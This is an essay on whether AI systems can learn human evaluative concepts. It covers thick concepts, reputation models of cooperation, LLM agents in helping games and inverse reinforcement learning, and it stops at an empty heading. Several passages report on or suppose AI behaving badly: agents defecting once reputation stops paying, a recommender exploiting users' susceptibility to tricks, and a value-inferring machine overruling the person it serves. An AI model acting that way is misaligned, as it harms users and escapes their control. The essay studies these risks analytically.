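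We could analyse "kind" in a similar way. Roughly, a kind act is good because it aims at something good for another person, for that person's sake. Kirchin's example then looks less open-ended. Pleasure, healthy teeth and comfort are all good for the child, and the kind choice depends on which matters most at the time. An outsider would still have to learn how the community ranks these goods. But the same ranking would help with "generous", "cruel" and "selfish", so the outsider wouldn't have to start again with each word.

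A defender of McDowell could object that we can recognise the relevant kind of goodness only through the thick concept itself. Elstein and Hurka discuss a man who keeps building his beer-mat collection while Nazism rises around him. He doesn't show integrity, and the natural explanation is that his goal isn't important enough. The objection implies that we could know a goal was good in the ways relevant to courage and benevolence and still not know whether it was good in the way relevant to integrity. Elstein and Hurka find this deeply implausible. If the objection were right, a machine would gain much less from learning several evaluative words together.

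Their analysis makes the outsider's task easier, though still hard. Roberts observes that, on this kind of account, a set of neutral features may accompany every correct use of a word. An outsider would be very unlikely to find these features without engaging with the insiders' evaluations, but it wouldn't be impossible. An AI with millions of cases might be able to find them, even though the task is too difficult for an anthropologist working from field notes.

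### "Tall", "painful" and "kind"

The gap between a word's description and its use may have little to do with values. In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen compares thick words such as "generous" with "tall". Amy may count as tall among ballerinas but not among basketball players, because the meaning of "tall" doesn't fix a height. Similarly, a millionaire has to give more than a pauper to count as generous. Most people don't consider it selfish to spend £100 on shoes instead of giving the money to famine relief, but a buyer can sensibly wonder whether it is. In each case, the word's meaning leaves the cut-off open, whether or not that meaning includes an evaluation.

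Once people settle the cut-off, a thick word may follow a simple neutral pattern. Suppose the staff on a ward call it selfish to refuse a shift swap if the swap would save the colleague more than three times as much travel time as it would add for the person refusing. An outsider who had the rosters, the addresses and the staff's verdicts could estimate this ratio. If the staff condemned refusals at 4 to 1 but not at 2 to 1, he would know that the cut-off lay in between, and further cases would narrow it down. He could then predict their use of "selfish" without any idea why they object to these refusals, so McDowell's second premise would be false for a word like this.

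Staff on real wards make exceptions. They would probably not call a nurse selfish for refusing a swap because her father was dying, though they might if she wanted to watch football. Väyrynen thinks that words with several dimensions can also become predictable once the context settles which qualities matter and how much, as when a hiring committee looks for a good philosopher. He leaves open how many evaluative words work like this.

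Väyrynen also argues that words without any evaluative meaning can be just as hard to define. It is difficult to say what painful things have in common without using the concept of pain, and even "horse" and "red" are hard to define. The difficulty of defining "kind" is therefore poor evidence that evaluative words pose a special barrier to an outsider. Image classifiers learn to recognise horses from examples without a definition, and a machine might learn "kind" in the same way. This comparison assumes, though, that the machine's data include what the word is about.

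### Two learners

Suppose the hospital trains two AI systems. The first reads everything the staff have written about one another, including whom they call kind and why. The second gets only door-badge logs, rosters and payments, with no human words.

The system that reads has seen insiders praise, blame, excuse and argue with each other, so it is not an outsider in McDowell's sense. Those exchanges are much of what an anthropologist would want to know about. The system can also predict one evaluative word from another, since people who call a nurse "warm" will probably also call her "kind". Today's language models are in much the same position. When they use "kind" as we do, that shows a machine can learn the word from insiders, which is compatible with McDowell's argument.

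The system with only logs and payments is more of an outsider than McDowell's imagined visitor, who at least hears people use the word "kind". Without examples of the word, the system can't learn where it applies, though it might form a similar category by itself if kindness is a natural abstraction. For instance, it might group together nurses who keep returning to the same room at night and accept inconvenient shift swaps.

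The hospital could test McDowell's second premise by giving this system the staff's verdicts on half of the nurses, with "kind" and "unkind" replaced by A and B, and having it sort the other half. Success would be impressive only if the new cases were unlike the old ones. A system given a hundred examples of nurses staying late with dying patients could classify another such nurse correctly without having learned what she has in common with a nurse who tells a colleague an unwelcome truth.

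Failure would be harder to interpret, because the hospital's records might be incomplete. A badge log may record that a nurse spent ten minutes with a patient but not whether she comforted or mocked him, so two nurses with identical logs could deserve opposite verdicts. Shapelessness is the much stronger claim that there would be no neutral pattern to find even if the records contained every neutral fact.

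### Predicting a word and grasping its point

A system might predict very well how people use a word without grasping why they care about it. Elstein and Hurka discuss Hilary Putnam's example of surgeons before anaesthesia, who caused great pain but were not normally being cruel. A system that learned "cruel" from that period would correctly find that people didn't apply the word to surgeons for hurting patients during operations. Suppose anaesthetics then become available, but one surgeon keeps operating without them because he can't be bothered to learn how to use them. A system that had learned only the old pattern would still exempt him, while one that understood cruelty as causing harm out of a desire for it or indifference to it would recognise that he no longer had an excuse.

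Understanding why villagers value chastity doesn't require agreeing with them. But prediction and understanding may not stay separate as prediction improves. A system that applied the word "chaste" as insiders do, through every new technology, excuse and change of circumstances, would probably have to represent something very close to the word's point. McDowell's defenders could then say it was no longer an outsider. But if they say this about every successful predictor, nothing could count against the second premise, and we couldn't use the argument to predict which machines will fail.

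### Evidence from language models

Language models can tell moral standards from other kinds, but they seem to use much the same internal mechanisms for all of them. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, others differed in prudence, etiquette, artistic quality or the strength of someone's evidence, and a further group involved no judgement of anyone's conduct. Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept the 227 that passed their test of agreement.

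The models completed phrases ending in "is morally" or just "is". To find out what produced the verdicts, the researchers copied the output of individual *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier words, from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how much the answer changed. For each model, an earlier search had identified ten heads that seemed responsible for moral answers. These heads mattered about as much for the other standards. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other standards, was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

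The models could nevertheless identify which standard was at stake. When the researchers asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models favored the raters' answer over the other four standards 81% to 92% of the time. This information only slightly influenced the verdicts. The researchers removed or swapped the part of the internal activity that carried the category in eight models. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

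The result resembles Elstein and Hurka's picture of a general evaluation combined with a separate description. It supports that picture only weakly, because the models gave thin verdicts such as "justified" or "wrong", and the experiment didn't test where they would apply "kind" or "cruel". When the word "morally" was left out, the ten heads mattered just as much for phrases in which something good or bad happened to a person, so they may respond partly to how things go for people, not only to whether someone behaved well.

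*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines situations that share a moral label but have little else in common. In one dataset, kicking a child out of his birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke weed are both labelled as subverting authority. The researchers trained BERT, a small, older language model, on 7,500 examples, and it did much better on those than on new ones. For short statements of moral rules, its training accuracy approached 100% within a few rounds, so the gap wasn't simply because the examples were hard to fit.

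Liu and colleagues reduced the task to two labels and increased the training set from 1,000 to as many as 210,000 examples. Accuracy on new cases improved slightly on one moral dataset and not at all on the other, but when the same kind of model classified film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy kept rising with more data. The researchers argue that a model can label a new moral situation correctly only if it has learned from a very similar one.

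This is what we would expect if the situations had no common pattern in their ordinary meaning. But the labels may also be part of the reason. Many people wouldn't think of authority first when they heard about the birthday party, and a model can't reliably predict labels that people assign inconsistently. The film reviews are evaluations too, but a reviewer who calls a film dull has already made the judgement, so the model only has to recognise it. In the moral datasets, the model often has to infer the judgement from a description of what someone did.

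Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, a larger model, to write the moral rule behind a situation. On one dataset, when the model named the moral category before writing the rule, the word overlap between its rules and human-written ones rose from 0.23 to 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluative category seems to help a model connect situations that look different, though people had supplied the categories.

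The models that Liga and colleagues tested may not have overcome BERT's difficulty, because their task was easier. They judged short phrases on which people agreed, and the wording sometimes contained the evaluation. "Mocking", for example, is arguably a thick word itself. A model that reads about someone mocking a crying child has therefore already received an insider's judgement, whereas a true outsider would have only the sounds and movements in the room.

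## Whether cooperation forces the same standards of reputation

An outsider that never learned our words might still arrive at similar standards if it had to live among others. Agents, human or not, might sometimes help strangers even though it leaves them worse off. If they help everyone, an agent that accepts help and never gives any will do better than they do. Others will copy it, and eventually nobody will help. The helpers can prevent this by finding out who has helped others and refusing those who haven't. So agents who help strangers seem to need some measure of each other's helpfulness.

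### Help from a third party

Biologists call this arrangement *indirect reciprocity*. In direct reciprocity, Ana helps Ben and Ben later helps Ana. In indirect reciprocity, Ana helps Ben, and Cy helps Ana because he has heard about it. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models this with a simple game. A computer repeatedly picks two players at random. One of them can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b. Everyone starts with an *image score* of 0, gains a point for each act of help and loses a point for each refusal.

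Each player has a fixed threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. Nowak and Sigmund gave 100 players random thresholds, from −5 (help everyone) to +6 (help no one), and let them leave offspring in proportion to their winnings. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of 0. They helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused. Each player had only 2.5 encounters per generation on average, so there was almost no chance that someone they had helped would help them in return.

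The players had to judge each other to sustain cooperation. When they looked only at their own scores and ignored the recipient's, they cooperated less than 0.1% of the time. Helping everyone unconditionally also undermined cooperation in the long run. If everyone is helping, unconditional helpers do as well as players who discriminate, so they can become more common by chance. Defectors, who never help, can then exploit them. When Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional random changes of strategy, the population cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection.

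They also proved that this kind of cooperation can be stable only if

q > c / b,

where q is the probability that a player knows the recipient's reputation. To see why, consider a nurse whose colleagues all discriminate. Refusing to cover a shift saves her c. The next time she needs help, the colleague she asks knows about her refusal with probability q and turns her down, which costs her b. Refusing therefore pays if c is greater than q × b. If covering a shift costs 1 and is worth 5, the probability has to be above 0.2.

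Cooperation requires people to know enough reputations and to have time to benefit from a good one. In a simplified version of the model, where everyone either gives or receives in each round, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c) / (bq − c), where b is the benefit of help, c is its cost and q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation. If the benefit is five times the cost, this is 9 rounds when q is 0.25 and 1.5 rounds when everyone knows everyone's reputation. Reputations also spread less easily in large groups. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20 but only 18% of a population of 100.

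A society where nobody helps strangers can also be stable. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, with full information and ten rounds on average, discriminators take over from defectors only if they start as more than about 24% of the population. Cooperation is therefore not inevitable, and the argument is only that agents who do cooperate with strangers in this way must keep track of reputations.

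### Refusing a bad person

Image scoring has an obvious flaw because it penalizes every refusal, even one the strategy requires. Suppose Ben has refused to help ten colleagues, and Ana, who has always helped, now refuses to help him. She loses a point, just as he did for each refusal. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that discriminators damage their own reputations when they punish others.

This does little damage until people make mistakes. Suppose everyone's reputation is either good or bad and known to all, and people help those with good reputations and refuse the rest. In 1% of cases, someone intends to help but fails, perhaps because her car breaks down. Under image scoring she gets a bad reputation, the next person to refuse her gets one too, and so on. If everyone has one chance to help per round, the share of people with good reputations shrinks by 1% each round and falls to half after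 69 rounds. If the rule excuses people who refuse someone with a bad reputation, the share stays at about 99%.

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for every rule that could survive such errors and found eight, now called the *leading eight*. The rules they considered take into account what the donor did, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. These combine into eight possible situations, each of which can be judged good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The table compares the leading eight with image scoring and with two of their well-known members, simple standing and stern judging.

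| Donor | Recipient | Action | Leading eight | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Good | Good | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Bad | Good | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Good | Bad | Helps | Either | Good | Good | Bad |
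| Bad | Bad | Helps | Either | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Refuses | Either | Bad | Good | Good |

All eight rules agree on the first five verdicts. Anyone who helps a good person gets a good reputation, even if they had a bad one before, and anyone who refuses to help a good person gets a bad reputation. A good person can refuse to help a bad person and keep their good reputation. The last three verdicts can each go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. The theory therefore leaves open whether someone who helps a wrongdoer is generous or complicit, and human moralities also differ on this question.

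The open situations are rare in a society that works. If 1% of people have a bad reputation, two of them meet in only one encounter in 10,000, so the verdict on what they do to each other hardly affects anyone's payoff. Good people who follow these rules refuse to help bad ones, so such help is rare too.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, found a similar pattern for groups of three who can pay into a common pool. This setup has 12 situations and 4,096 possible rules. The 128 most robust rules share five verdicts and differ freely on the other seven. They require everyone to contribute when both partners are good, and they allow a good player to withhold a contribution when exactly one partner is bad. When the pool doubled all contributions, 656 combinations of a rule and a cooperative strategy were stable, compared with 128 when it multiplied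 them by 1.1 and 24 when it multiplied them by 1.02. Societies that gain little from cooperating would therefore have fewer workable standards to choose from.

### When people disagree about who is good

The leading eight rules rely on everyone agreeing about everyone's reputation. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied what happens without this agreement. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that the rules become less effective when people form their own opinions from unreliable information, because one disagreement can lead to others.

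Stern judging can make disagreements spread. Suppose Ana thinks Cy is bad, Ben thinks Cy is good, and Dan refuses to help Cy. Ana approves of Dan and Ben disapproves. If Dan had helped Cy, Ana would have disapproved and Ben would have approved. Either way, Ana and Ben end up disagreeing about Dan as well as Cy.

Let d be the share of people about whom Ana and Ben disagree, and s the probability that exactly one of them makes a mistake when judging an act. If both see everyone act once per round, the share in the next round is

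d(1 − s) + (1 − d)s.

The share of people they disagree about approaches one half however small s is, as long as it isn't zero, so eventually they agree no more often than they would by chance. If each misjudges 1% of acts, they disagree about a quarter of people after 17 rounds. Under image scoring they would keep disagreeing about only 2%, because neither considers who received the help.

Simulations in Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, illustrate the trade-off. With public reputations, a benefit five times the cost and an error rate of 1%, people helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing and 51% under image scoring. The difference between the first two shows that an open verdict can still matter. Simple standing approves of people who help everyone, who probably let defectors spread,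 as in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles. With private reputations, a rule close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring produced a moderate amount.

So even the fifth shared verdict, which excuses people who refuse someone bad, depends on how information spreads. A society with a public register could do best with a strict rule that considers the recipient's reputation, while one that relies on private impressions might do better by counting good deeds. The open verdicts also matter more when people disagree. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* reports that the leading eight recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, depending mainly on how they judge a good person who helps a bad one. In every case, helping someone in good standing is still good and refusing them is still bad.

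### Where AI agents get their standards

The simulated agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) had no human text from which to learn such standards. They started by refusing to cooperate with anyone and adjusted their behaviour to the payoffs. With reliable information about reputations, such agents could learn each of the eight cooperative strategies, which were stable if the agents gave future payoffs enough weight.

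But the researchers supplied the rule for assigning reputations. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) distinguishes an *assessment rule*, which determines who counts as good, from an *action rule*, which determines whom to help. The simulated agents learned only the action rule, discovering that helping those in good standing benefits the helper.

Agents built on language models can make their own assessments of one another. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told agents based on eight different models to maximise their own long-term gains in a helping game where no pair met twice. Without communication, agents based on six of the models never helped. When each recipient could send everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism, agents helped in 60% to 100% of encounters, depending on the model. They generally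 praised those who helped, and helped a persistent defector less and less as its reputation spread.

Incentives seem to explain part of this. If the agents knew when the game would end, and so knew that a good reputation would eventually become worthless, those based on reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when gossip was possible. Some chat models kept helping although it no longer served their goal. The reasoning models were therefore not simply following a learned rule that helping is good.

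The agents could still have learned their standard for judging each other from human text, where people usually praise generosity and condemn selfishness. Zhu and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when they didn't tell the agents which number was positive. So the agents relied on a shared convention that they did not reliably create themselves. With words like "generous", they had already learned the convention from human text.

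Cooperation also doesn't prove that agents share a standard. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that the same behaviour can come from shared expectations, strategic calculation or imitation. They had twelve language-model agents play a game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent could put up to 10 points into a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the four, so contributors got back 0.4 points for each point they put in. After each round, the researchers privately asked the agents what members typically contributed and what they ought to contribute.

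The agents' answers became more alike over time, especially about what was typical. Agents also tended to move their contributions towards the amount they had said was right, although this didn't clearly hold for GPT-4o-mini. These patterns are better evidence of a norm than contributions alone. But the questions changed the behaviour they were meant to measure, because the agents saw their own answers before the next round. Asking the questions raised average contributions in all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 points.

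Reputation had less influence in this experiment. Agents gave lower ratings to members who contributed less than the rest of their group, and those ratings affected who played with whom. But grouping agents using these ratings clearly raised contributions only for GPT-4o-mini, compared with just asking about expectations. Low contributors changed their behaviour much more when the group could talk. So the agents did judge each other by contribution, but those judgments weren't the main thing keeping contributions up.

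### Where the models agree

Pires and colleagues gave 21 language models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help a person with a good or bad reputation, and asked whether the donor was good or bad. When the recipient was good, 20 of the 21 models generally rated helping as good and refusing as bad. When the recipient was bad, most models still rated helping as good, but they differed on refusing. Compared with the norms in the table, many models' ratings fell between image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B's came close to stern judging.

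The models' judgments fit the theory only in part. The models agree about good recipients, where the theory allows only one verdict in each case, but many didn't accept its claim that a good person may refuse to help a bad one when reputations are public. We would also expect agreement about good recipients from ordinary moral talk, so it doesn't show whether the models followed the logic of cooperation or repeated what people say. Pires and colleagues describe the models' norms as a by-product of training. Nearly all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background suggested by their names, which no theory of cooperation requires.

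Cases where the theory and everyday sentiment disagree are a more informative test. Few people would praise someone for withholding money from a common pool because one of the other two members has a bad reputation, but the robust rules in Wei and colleagues' model require that praise. The researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game, calling the actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't influence the answers. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, much as image scoring does.

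The researchers then told the models that the aim was to find a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free riders, and that withholding could be acceptable. The models became more willing to excuse withholding when both partners were bad, but when only one was bad, they excused it in a minority of runs. This suggests that the two models, both from 2025, did not work out their standard from the requirements of the game. Newer models may do better. The requirement also comes from an idealised model with an infinite population and public reputations.

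Agents based on language models may also fail to act on reputations they can see. In *CoopEval* (2026), they gave less help to partners who had cooperated in the previous round than to partners with no history. Nobody following image scoring or any of the leading eight norms would do that. Giving the agents more information about a partner's past also made cooperation slightly less common.

### What a reputation leaves out

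Even if the argument from indirect reciprocity were perfect, it would support only some of our metrics. It gives agents a reason to value people who consistently help others, which covers part of contribution and one of several meanings of consistency. It gives them no reason to value empathy as a feeling, because an image score depends only on what people do, whatever their motives.

Nowak and Sigmund's simulations rewarded calculated helpfulness. When players could consider their own scores as well as the recipient's, and everyone knew everyone's score, the most common strategy was to help only while one's own score was below 1, since further good deeds would have brought no benefit. When only some players saw each act, the most common strategy was to help until one's own score reached 4, since establishing a good reputation then took more good deeds.

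A defender of empathy could reply that reputations cover only the acts someone saw. Someone who cares about others is more likely to help when nobody is watching, so cooperators would have a reason to look for signs of caring. This seems right for humans, but it makes empathy a proxy for reliability. Agents that could inspect each other's programs might find a better proxy and never think about feelings.

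The argument also covers only people who can take part in the exchange. An unconscious patient can't help anyone or report a nurse who neglects him. A staff reputation system could work well while ignoring how nurses treat such patients, as long as the nurses covered each other's shifts. Most of us would consider that neglect worse than refusing a shift, so a large part of our standards must come from something other than the need to cooperate.

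Agents may not need reputations to cooperate. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, but that contracts and mediators were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate. If a contract automatically penalizes anyone who breaks a promise, the parties have little reason to ask whether they can trust each other. A society of AI agents that could write and enforce such contracts might have less use for character judgements than we do.

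The hospital's evaluator isn't a member of the society it judges. It never needs a nurse to cover its shift, so it loses nothing if the nurses think badly of it. It may need to know their standards to predict what they will do, but knowing those standards wouldn't necessarily make a powerful system care about them. The language models that Pires and colleagues tested were also outsiders, because they judged the donors without playing the game.

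An AI that relied on thousands of suppliers and technicians who could refuse to work with it would have a reason to find out which of them kept their promises, and to keep its own. That reason would weaken as the AI needed them less. Helping someone for the sake of its reputation makes sense only if the probability that people find out what it did is greater than c / b, where c is what the AI gives up by helping and b is the most it can expect from people in return. If c is 1 and b is 0.5, then c / b is 2, which no probability can exceed.

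## Whether values can be read off human behaviour

An AI that doesn't need our help may have no reason of its own to adopt our standards, so its developers would have to supply them. Nobody knows how to write out every human standard, but the AI could infer what people value from what they do. For example, the hospital's managers have hired and promoted thousands of people, and a system could study those decisions to learn which qualities the managers care about.

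### From actions to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function it serves. A system that has this function can act in situations the person never faced, and it may serve the person's goals better than the person did.

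Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. As Martin points out in a university lecture, even a reward of zero for everything fits, because every action is equally good for someone who wants nothing. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

People also make mistakes, so later methods often assume that they usually, but not always, choose the option they value more. A common version uses the same formula that reward models use for preferences. It multiplies r(A) − r(B), the difference in how much the person values options A and B, by β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If a manager chooses A 80% of the time, β × (r(A) − r(B)) is about 1.39. The manager may care a lot about the difference and choose carelessly, or care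 only a little and choose carefully.

Many human errors are systematic. Some people, for example, always underestimate how long a job will take. A method for estimating people's values from their behaviour that allows only for random errors may infer that they like finishing late.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system can infer if it doesn't assume how rational people are. They describe a person as a reward R combined with a *planner* p, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes all their biases. The person's *policy* π is what they would do in every possible situation, so π = p(R). The system has to work out both p and R from π, which is a little like working out two numbers from their product.

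Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows a person's policy perfectly and can predict everything the person will do, so more observations can't help. Even then, every possible reward fits the person's behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into the same behaviour.

Suppose a manager always hires the outgoing applicant over an equally qualified quiet one. All of these explanations fit:

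| What the manager wants | How the manager acts on it |
|---|---|
| To hire outgoing applicants (1 point for each, 0 for a quiet one) | Always picks the option with the most points |
| To avoid hiring outgoing applicants (−1 point for each, 0 for a quiet one) | Always picks the option with the fewest points |
| Nothing (0 points for everything) | Hires outgoing applicants whatever the points |
| Good colleagues | Tries to pick the better colleague, but underrates quiet people |
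| Bad colleagues | Does what the manager in the previous row would do, by always working against this goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann call explanations like the first three *degenerate*. They fit any behaviour, and we learn nothing useful about the person from them. If the manager's reward is to do whatever the manager does, no hiring decision could be a mistake. The last row illustrates a more general problem. Whenever a planner and a reward explain someone's behaviour, the opposite reward explains it equally well if we also reverse the planner.

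An AI that can't rule out any reward function also can't guarantee a small loss by choosing a cautious plan. Suppose that according to one reward function the best plan scores 100 and the worst scores 0, and the AI chooses a plan that scores 70. The AI loses 30 points if that reward function is correct, but 70 if the opposite one is correct, because the plan that scored 0 was then the best. Whichever plan it chooses, one of the two losses will be at least 50, half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive a corrupted reward.

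### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would help here. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A program that contains a planner and a reward can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. Degenerate explanations, such as "follow this policy whatever the reward", are close to this limit because they add only a line or two to the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same policy and also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish between what someone values and the exact opposite.

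The explanation of a person's behaviour we would consider correct is probably longer, because it has to specify how far the person falls short of their goals in every situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's values would have to include that difference.

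Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest, but they only conjectured that the correct one is more complex. Their proof also depends on a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol, but they would have to know it first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

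### The quiet applicants

In practice, nobody would seriously believe that a manager wants bad colleagues. The harder choice is between explanations that are all plausible. Suppose a manager has chosen between a quiet and an outgoing applicant 100 times, and hired the outgoing one 80 times. The applicants in each pair had the same qualifications. The manager may

- have a taste for boldness, and want bold people on the ward even if they do the job no better;
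- have a prejudice, such as an uneasiness around quiet people that influences the decision although the manager would like to ignore it; or
- be mistaken, and want the best nurses but wrongly believe that quiet people perform worse.

If we set β to 1 in the formula for imperfect choices, the total pull towards outgoing applicants is about 1.39. The hiring records only give us this total, not how much of it is taste, prejudice or mistake.

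The hospital now asks a system to choose new staff according to "what managers value". If the manager's preference for outgoing applicants is entirely a matter of taste, the system should favour them as much as the manager does. If it is entirely prejudice or mistake, the system should treat quiet applicants equally. As with the choice of target outcome, someone still has to decide which it is, even if the system learns better from the same records.

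If the hospital showed the manager good evidence that quiet nurses do equally well, and the manager then started hiring them, most of us would conclude that the earlier decisions were a mistake. That assumes people's choices reflect their values better when they are well informed. Someone else might say that the manager had felt pressured by the evidence to give up a legitimate taste. If the manager's choices didn't change, the cause could be taste, prejudice or a stubborn distrust of statistics. Armstrong and Mindermann's result already covers such experiments, because a policy includes what the manager would do after seeing the evidence.

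Looking inside the manager's head might help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but the call is rational in both cases. If we could read the procedure she followed, we could see whether she called expecting to win or to lose, but we would first need to know what each part of the procedure represented.

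Similarly, brain research might one day show whether the manager's decisions depend on a belief about performance, but it would probably be less useful for telling taste from prejudice. Uneasiness around quiet people might count as a taste if the manager approves of it and as a prejudice if not, so we still have to decide how much that approval should matter.

### Whose assumptions

A system that infers values therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and compare the need for them to David Hume's point that facts alone don't tell us what ought to be the case.

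Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give several examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. A third is that a system should ignore the unconscious prejudices a person would like to be rid of. This would help with the quiet applicants if the manager wanted to be rid of such prejudices.

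Programmers may add assumptions like these without noticing, for example when they correct what look like obvious errors in the data. If a programmer at the hospital deletes every hiring decision that took less than a minute, they have assumed that quick decisions don't show what managers value.

Managers may not judge their own decisions reliably, because people disagree about what is rational, sometimes change their minds, and tend to overlook their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some switched after hearing an argument for one of the answers. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The system's conclusions would therefore depend partly on who supplied the assumptions and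 how the hospital asked for them. A personnel department might classify every preference for outgoing nurses as an error, while the head of a busy emergency ward might call it good judgement.

A system that classifies more of people's behaviour as error has more reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine trying to serve an irrational person's preferences could end up taking control away from that person.

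Treating errors as values is also harmful. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Whether users finished it depended on their preferences, such as genre, and their susceptibility to tricks, such as cliffhangers. A system that knew both and tried to maximise viewing got users to finish about 77% of the videos, but left them on average 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always recommended the video the user would like best got users to finish only about 46%, but left them about 3 points better off. The researchers could calculate these figures only because they had decided in advance which features were preferences and which were tricks.

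### What people say about themselves

Managers explain their hiring decisions, complain about their own habits and regret turning some people down. If a manager says, "I should have given that quiet applicant a chance," that seems to be the kind of evidence that the hiring records lack.

But speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. The manager may only want to sound fair, so to use the statement as evidence, the system has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their regrets. Most people would accept this assumption, so speech is a good practical answer to the problem, though it doesn't refute the theorem. This answer works less well when people's words and actions conflict. Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't say what they really want, and that Netflix found people's viewing habits more useful for its business than their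 ratings.

Another reply is that people constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. An AI could pick up many of these from human text. It might even form categories like "goal" and "mistake" by itself if these are natural abstractions. But if it got its assumptions from us, the fact that it agreed with us about what managers value would be weak evidence that it had discovered anything independently.

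Some developers already use language models to turn what people say into numerical values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tests whether those values are consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates from someone's description of what they like that they would pay at most $300 for hotel room X and $380 for room Y. If the rooms cost $200 and $250, X is worth $100 more than its price to that person, and Y is worth $130 more. The model should then also estimate that the person would prefer Y until its price rose by $30.

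The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, nine short descriptions of what someone wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. For five of the models, no single set of dollar values fitted the average answers for any of the nine descriptions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the same was clear for four of the nine. Even the best-fitting values typically missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers.

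Ford and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and didn't ask people the questions, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent than models, or which of a model's answers would be closer to what a person wanted. The test also didn't involve judging people. Still, a hospital that asked a model how much its managers value empathy should check whether a different kind of question produces a different weight.

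### When ambiguity is harmless

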